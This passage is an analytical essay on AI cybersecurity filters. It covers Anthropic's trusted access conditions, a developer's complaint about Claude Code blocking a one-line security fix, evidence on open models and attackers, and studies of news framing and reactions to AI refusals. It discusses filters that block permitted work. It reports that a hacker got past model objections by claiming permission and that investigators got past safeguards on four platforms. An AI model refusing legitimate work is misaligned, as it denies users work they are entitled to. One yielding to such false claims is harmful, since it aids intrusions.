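| Data | Anthropic keeps the data to look for misuse, with an exception for some organisations |
| Security | Defense users must adopt stronger login protection and stop using API keys by December 15 |
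| Work for clients | Needs separate approval; customer-facing products can't apply yet |
| Top tier | Anthropic reviews each new organisation together with the US government |

These conditions are sensible. Attackers steal API keys, and one criminal group in the September report attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Such a group would first try a programme that loosened restrictions without checking who was applying.

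The conditions also burden some applicants more than others. A bank with a compliance department can fill in the forms once and give access to its whole security team. A freelance penetration tester can't get the Red Team Access tier and needs separate approval to use the programme on a client's systems. A business whose main work isn't defensive may not qualify, and Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

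In February 2026, OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which also asked individual users to verify their identity. Neither company's programme does much to help someone who didn't know their work would count as security work.

### A developer locked out of his own fix

*Fuck your AI safeguards*, a complaint published on the software blog ./techtipsy on November 19, 2026, covers most of these burdens. In it, a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a project he was working on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

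He considered the trusted access programme and rejected it because of the wait, the identity check, the data retention and the chance that Anthropic would turn him down. He is mostly right about the terms, but he overstates one when he says that applicants lose any exemption from data retention. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it.

It is less clear whether the block was a mistake. Anthropic says all users can find vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues without approval. If the filter stopped the one-line fix, it blocked something the company says it allows. But he also writes that the model he used instead "proved that the issue is there", and that he wants to know whether public attack code would work against his services. Anthropic calls this exploit validation and warns that filters may interrupt it. The post doesn't include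 the request or the notice, so readers can't tell which kind of work the filter blocked.

He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model that anyone can download and run. His product is now safer, but he lost some time and patience, and Anthropic lost the work. His conclusion that the company has "made the world an unsafer place" doesn't follow from his own case, because he fixed the flaw. It would hold for a developer who gave up and left the flaw in place.

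### Do filters hurt defenders more than attackers?

The same post contains a popular argument against filters, that criminals don't have to ask for approval because they use models without safeguards. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Open models without working restrictions are good enough for attacks.
2. Attackers use them.
3. Filters keep defenders from using the best models.
4. Therefore filters hurt defenders more than attackers.

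Before looking at the evidence, it helps to write down what a filter gains and loses:

net benefit = *A* × (harm with the filtered model − harm with the next best model) − *D* × (value of the filtered model − value of the next best model)

Here *A* is the number of harmful tasks that the filter stops and *D* is the number of harmless ones. Both brackets depend on how much better the filtered model is than whatever people use instead. If open models are nearly as good, the filter prevents little harm, but it also does little to hinder defenders, who can download those models, as the developer did. Critics therefore can't easily claim both that open models make filters pointless and that filters leave defenders helpless.

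They can reply that attackers switch models more easily, because many employers forbid staff to paste company code into an unapproved model and criminals have no such rule. That's a fair point, and it makes the argument depend on how quickly each side can switch, which nobody seems to have measured.

#### How good open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models in summer 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the older Claude models AISI used for comparison.

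So the first premise holds for ordinary hacking. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but adds that attackers can't simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign by itself.

The argument that attackers can get the same help elsewhere is weaker for the most advanced skills. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. In December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of another jump at the frontier. A filter on the newest model may therefore keep that help from attackers for some months, until they can get it elsewhere.

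Those months are useful if defenders spend them fixing vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that the Linux kernel project fixed over a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. None of this applies to biology, because AISI tested only hacking.

#### What attackers use

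The NCSC's November 24 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, described a rise since September in attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as blaming hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers are easy to overlook, but they sell access to other companies' models, which can include restricted ones such as Claude.

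Anthropic's September cases also show attackers using restricted models, often with keys stolen from paying customers. Uren describes a not especially skilled hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged his requests a total of ten times, and he got past each objection by insisting he had permission.

The second premise is only half true, and the part that is false doesn't clearly support either side. If attackers can use restricted models this easily, the restrictions on those models did little to stop them. But attackers who choose Claude over a free alternative presumably benefit from it, and a better filter would reduce that benefit. The Ethiopian hacker used models that predate the stricter filters introduced with Opus 4.7, so his success is little evidence of how well those filters work. Zhipu's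 retreat from Fable 5 suggests that stricter filters can make a difference.

#### What defenders lose

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks noisy and so fairly easy to detect, at least for now. On this evidence, most organisations need to patch their software and protect their keys more than they need a model that writes exploits. Anthropic allows patching and code review without approval, so the filters should not hinder these defenders much if they work as described, though the developer's complaint suggests they may not.

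Restrictions burden specialists more, because they need to know whether a flaw is exploitable before they spend a week fixing it. Trusted access is available to them under the conditions above.

Defenders would be at a disadvantage even without filters. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that they can't use AI the way attackers can. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, thinks AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. A hospital can't let an agent experiment on its network the way an attacker can let one fail repeatedly on someone else's. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* gives a more hopeful view, listing hardening systems and detecting threats among the gains.

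The argument is strongest against a broad filter on a mid-level model, because attackers can easily switch to another model while harmless users lose time. It is much weaker when the filter is narrow and the model is the most capable one available, where it applies least. Even where the argument holds, it supports more accurate filters and quicker approval better than it supports having no filters.

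### Which way each gap leans

A story that omits one of these facts will usually help the company, critics who want looser restrictions, or critics who want tighter ones.

| Missing fact | Public since | Whom the gap helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers did much of their damage before Anthropic banned them | September 2026 | The company |
| Fable 5 was available for only about a quarter of the period in the misuse report | September 2026 | The company |
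| Zhipu gave up on Fable 5 because of its safeguards | September 2026 | Both kinds of critic |
| GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms | November 2026 | The companies |
| GAO ran one test per platform, before Fable 5 existed | November 2026 | Those who want tighter filters |
| Mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help in the laboratory | February 2026 | Companies and those who want tighter filters |
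| That trial used models from mid-2025 | February 2026 | Those who want looser filters |
| Blocked security professionals can apply for access | April 2026 | Those who want looser filters |
| The programme has waiting times, identity checks and data retention | October 2026, for the current terms | The company |
| Open models are only months behind on hacking | July 2026 | The companies |
| Many attackers use restricted models | June 2026 | Those who want looser filters |
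| Good security practice would stop nearly all the AI attacks that the NCSC saw | November 2026 | Those who want tighter filters |

A writer covering Fable 5 in its first week could have used only the biology trial and the access programme from the table. A writer in late November could have used all of it, though a short story needs only a fact or two. A report on the GAO test mainly needs the date and the number of tests. A report on a blocked developer needs both the access programme and its conditions, because mentioning only one would mislead readers about how much help he could get.

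## Experiments and surveys on how framing affects public opinion

Leaving a fact out of a news story helps a company or its critics only if the omission changes what readers believe. Researchers have tested how news framing affects belief, mostly on political issues, though one recent study used factory robots. Others have studied how users react when an AI declines to answer and what the public wants from AI regulation. None of the studies below showed people a news story about an AI blocking a request and then asked what they thought of the restriction, so applying the findings to safety restrictions takes some guesswork.

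### Framing effects in politics

In a typical framing experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a message and compare their answers. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 such experiments on political issues. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Most psychologists call an effect medium when it is about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person past roughly a fifth of the population. Effects were small in the more realistic experiments where people met competing frames.

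The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how competing frames affect opinion on managing urban growth and on whether an extremist group may hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition changed framing effects without eliminating them. If the same is true of AI news, ten rewrites of the "hello" story may persuade a given reader less than one good argument, though they will reach more readers.

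Chong and Druckman later found that competing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The news about Claude Fable 5 arrived in a similar sequence, with complaints about strict filters on June 10 and alarm about weak ones from June 12. Based on these findings, someone who followed both would probably have ended the month more worried about weak filters, although this is only a prediction.

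Frames may also have less effect when people already hold firm views. *Framing Effects*, a research summary, describes an experiment that Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters fell back on their party loyalties, whichever side the frame favored. Few people have a party line on AI filters, so a story could influence them more than the frames influenced the Swiss voters, though somebody who already distrusts Anthropic may react more as those voters did.

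*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports a survey by Brewer and colleagues in which people who understood AI less were more susceptible to negative framing. This may well apply to most readers, who have never heard of a safety classifier. But the finding is a correlation, and people who understand AI less probably differ in other ways too.

### The robot experiment

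The experiment closest to technology news concerns industrial robots that work alongside people. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, recruited 1,151 people to match the German working population in age and gender. They randomly gave each person one of six invented newspaper articles. Each article had a headline and a few sentences, and all six used the same picture.

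Each article covered jobs, workers' autonomy or safety, with a positive and a negative version for each topic. The positive safety article said robots could reduce severe injuries by 30%, while the negative one said they could increase them by the same amount.

Participants rated the article on eight scales, such as one from "reassuring" to "frightening". They then answered nine questions about such robots in general, three each on risks, benefits and overall value.

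Framing had a large effect on the article ratings, accounting for about 38% of the variation in the combination of the eight scales that best separated the two groups. This mostly shows that people can tell good news from bad, and Brauner and colleagues included the ratings to check that readers had noticed the framing. The equivalent figure for views about the robots themselves was 5%.

| View of the robots, from 0 to 100% | After a positive article | After a negative article | Difference |
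|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61.4% | 55.8% | 5.6 points |
| Benefits | 64.8% | 62.8% | 2.0 points |
| Overall value | 60.0% | 56.8% | 3.2 points |

All three differences are statistically significant but small, ranging from about a tenth to a third of a standard deviation. A reader could find an article frightening and still think nearly the same of robots as someone who read a cheerful one.

Brauner and colleagues label the first row "perceived risks" and write that risk was higher after negative articles, although the figure they report for those articles is lower. Their appendix gives the average answer to each question, and those averages reproduce the figures only if a high score means robots seem safe.

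The same mix-up probably affects their most striking conclusion, that after negative news a high perceived risk becomes a "dealbreaker" which benefits can't offset. For people who read a negative article, the published coefficients give roughly

value = constant + 0.69 × safety + 0.63 × benefit − 0.32 × safety × benefit

An extra unit of perceived benefit therefore adds 0.63 − 0.32 × safety. This amount is larger when robots seem less safe, so benefits counted for more among worried readers, the opposite of what we would expect if low perceived safety were a dealbreaker. These numbers don't support the conclusion a company might draw from the paper, that it's pointless to explain a filter's benefits to a worried public.

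The published statistics also imply that the comparisons of averages used only about 956 people and five of the six groups. Brauner and colleagues have released their data, so others could check both problems. They predicted the basic result, a large effect on article ratings and a small one on views of robots, and it fits the political research reasonably well.

The experiment had no neutral article, so it can't show whether good news raised opinions or bad news lowered them. It measured views only once, right after participants finished reading, so it didn't test whether any effect lasted. Participants also had to read the article they were given, while newspaper readers can skip one.

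The articles also differed in their facts as well as their emphasis, since some said injuries would fall by 30% and others said they would rise by 30%. Two honest stories about a filter would rarely contradict each other like that. Instead, one would leave out the filter's error rate or the danger it is meant to reduce. If contradictory articles move opinion by only a few points, a single omission might move it even less, unless readers would never have guessed the missing fact.

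### When an AI declines to answer

People also form views of restrictions by encountering them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how 599 American adults reacted when an AI system said it was unable to answer a question. In some groups, the system added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. These responses were admissions of ignorance, not safety blocks.

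Each person saw 18 general questions, on subjects such as health and law, with answers prepared in advance. Some answers were correct and some were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. Depending on the group, the system declined none, two or four of the questions, with or without an explanation.

People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations helped only when refusals were rare.

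| Refusals among 18 questions | Satisfaction without an explanation (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41, not a significant improvement |

Even the best of these scores is poor. Nahar and colleagues think that explanations stop working when a system refuses too often, which is plausible. But people may instead have tired of the wording. Each explanation appeared once in the groups with two refusals and twice in those with four, and a repeated excuse sounds like boilerplate. If so, a company could improve its scores by writing more specific notices, without blocking fewer requests.

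Refusals did not significantly change people's overall rating of the system. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. This suggests that most people can dislike a refusal without turning against the product. It is another reason to be cautious about judging a model by angry forum posts, since each post may describe one bad moment.

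When the system didn't refuse, people also rated its answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. This doesn't support a company's hope that its filter will make users trust the model more, though trusting a model's facts is different from trusting its safety.

It is unclear how much of this applies to safety blocks. Participants had not chosen the questions and lost nothing when they got no answer, unlike a programmer whose job stops halfway. A safety notice also hints that the user did something wrong, which "I found conflicting information" does not. Refusals, at 11% or 22% of questions, were far more common than blocks appear to be in ordinary use of Claude.

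Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work that is closer to the subject. Pasch found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds much lower than ordinary answers. Zheng and colleagues found that people liked explained refusals better than blunt ones but still preferred to get what they had asked for. All these studies concern people who experienced the refusal themselves. Someone who reads about a stranger's blocked question may be less annoyed and find it easier to see the filter's purpose.

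### Telling people about safeguards

In a May 2024 survey about AI systems that might have feelings, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) varied what people read about safeguards. Average public support for an AI project was 0.25 when people read that it had safeguards, −0.70 when they read that it had none, and 0.04 when they read nothing about safeguards.

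Compared with reading nothing, reading that safeguards were missing lowered support by 0.74, while reading that they existed raised it by only 0.21. One explanation is that people assume some protection exists unless they hear otherwise.

This is a distant comparison, because the safeguards were meant to protect the AI from suffering rather than to protect people from the AI. If the pattern did carry over, a report that a filter had failed would move opinion more than a report that a filter existed. Leaving safeguards out of a story would also do less damage to a company than wrongly stating that there are none.

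In the same survey, 85% of the public wanted developers to begin implementing safeguards now, which shows how easily people agree with a vague question. As Dreksler and colleagues point out, the question didn't specify which risks the safeguards should address or whom they should protect. It also didn't mention any drawback. A company could not fairly cite the 85% as support for a filter that blocks questions about cancer.

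### Safety or innovation?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The aim of a proposal was either "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" or "strengthening technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

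People chose safety proposals more often, by 12 percentage points. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and the aim could not affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

0.57 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.12

which makes *p* about 61%. That is a clear majority, but about two choices in five still went to innovation.

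The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India and not statistically significant in China. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who already differed in how risky they thought AI was and did not try to change their views, so the survey doesn't show that stories about jailbreaks build support for filters by frightening people.

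The survey's questions are a poor fit for safety restrictions on AI models. They covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but not chatbots. Respondents weighed safety against innovation, which is rather abstract. Someone happy to trade some innovation for safety might feel differently about losing an answer about their own blood test.

The result on who writes the rules may matter more for filters than the result on safety. People preferred rules from governments to rules from firms by roughly three points overall, including in the US, the UK, Germany and China, while people in Brazil slightly preferred firms. A filter like Anthropic's is mostly a rule a firm has written for itself. People can therefore want more safety and still object to the filter, as those who use the control frame do. A survey that offers only "safety" or "innovation" would miss them.

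An older German survey offered a better set of answer options. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the survey's telephone interviews with 1,506 people, conducted in June 2023. Respondents could say that the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, or that they didn't know. Their support for having legal requirements at all depended strongly on their answer. A pollster could ask the same about filters, and should keep the "don't know" option, since many people will have no opinion until someone asks for one.

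The public also worries more about AI than specialists do. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate imagined developments in AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. Reporters who quote mainly annoyed specialists about a safety filter may therefore be quoting people who worry less about AI than their readers do.

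### From story to opinion, link by link

The claim that coverage shapes what people believe about filters consists of smaller, linked claims. Researchers have tested several of them, but on subjects other than filters.

| Link | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A story's slant changes how readers rate the story | Robots | Large effect |
| It changes what they think of the subject | Politics, robots | Medium in politics, small for robots |
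| Competing frames weaken the effect | Politics | Yes, but some effect remains |
| The effect lasts | Politics | It tends to fade within days or weeks |
| An explanation makes a refusal more acceptable | Admissions of ignorance | Yes, when refusals are rare |
| A story about a blocked request changes views on filters | None of these studies | Inferred |
| An error rate or a reason in the story changes those views | None of these studies | Inferred |
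| Changed views lead people to switch products or demand new rules | Other political behaviour | Inferred; framing barely affected behaviour |

Some inferences in the table are safer than others. A story about a blocked request very likely has some effect on opinions of the filter, since framing has had some effect on many other subjects. The effect of reporting an error rate is much harder to predict. "The filter wrongly blocks 5 in every 1,000 harmless questions" could reassure a reader who had pictured constant interruptions and annoy one who had assumed that mistakes almost never happen.

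### An experiment with one blocked request

A fairly cheap experiment could test the two links that matter most here. Everyone would read the same short news story, about a pharmacist who asks a chatbot how a common heart drug becomes poisonous and gets blocked. The researchers would randomly assign readers to four versions:

- the story alone
- the story with the error rate, for example that the filter wrongly blocks about 5 in every 1,000 harmless questions
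- the story with the reason, that the company blocks such questions because a few people might use the answers to poison somebody
- the story with both

A fifth group would read an unrelated article, providing the neutral comparison that the robot experiment lacked. The researchers would add filler sentences about the pharmacist's day to the shorter versions to keep the length equal. They would invent the company and the figures, and tell all participants so at the end.

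Readers would then say whether the filter is too strict, about right or not strict enough, or answer "don't know". They would also rate their support for it from 1 to 7, estimate how many of 1,000 harmless questions it blocks, and say who is mainly responsible for the pharmacist's trouble. The estimate would show whether readers had learned the error rate from the story, and whether those who wanted a looser filter did so despite knowing it.

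The analysis is simple. Let *E* be 1 if the story gives the error rate and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R* be the same for the reason. Then

support = *a* + *bE* + *cR* + *dER*

where *b* is the effect of adding the error rate alone, *c* is the effect of adding the reason alone, and *d* is any extra effect of having both. There are grounds to expect *d* to be positive. An error rate without a reason tells readers how much trouble a filter causes and not what they get for it, while a reason without a rate leaves them to imagine how much trouble there is.

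The robot experiment suggests planning for an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers would need about 1,400 people across the four versions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of that size for the rate or the reason. Detecting an extra effect *d* of the same size would take about four times as many people, or 5,600. A team that can recruit only the smaller sample should say in advance that it can't settle whether the two facts work better together.

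The results would be more useful if the researchers asked the same questions again two weeks later, after giving half of the readers a story about someone who got dangerous help past the same filter. This would show whether the first story's effect lasts and how a story with the opposite complaint changes it. The researchers could also let people choose between a chatbot with this filter and one with a looser filter for a short task of their own, because people's survey answers don't always match the products they use.

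It would be a mistake for editors to leave out the error rate, even if the experiment found that including it had no effect. The experiment measures what typical readers do with a fact after one quick reading, but a careful reader still needs the number to judge whether a filter is any good.
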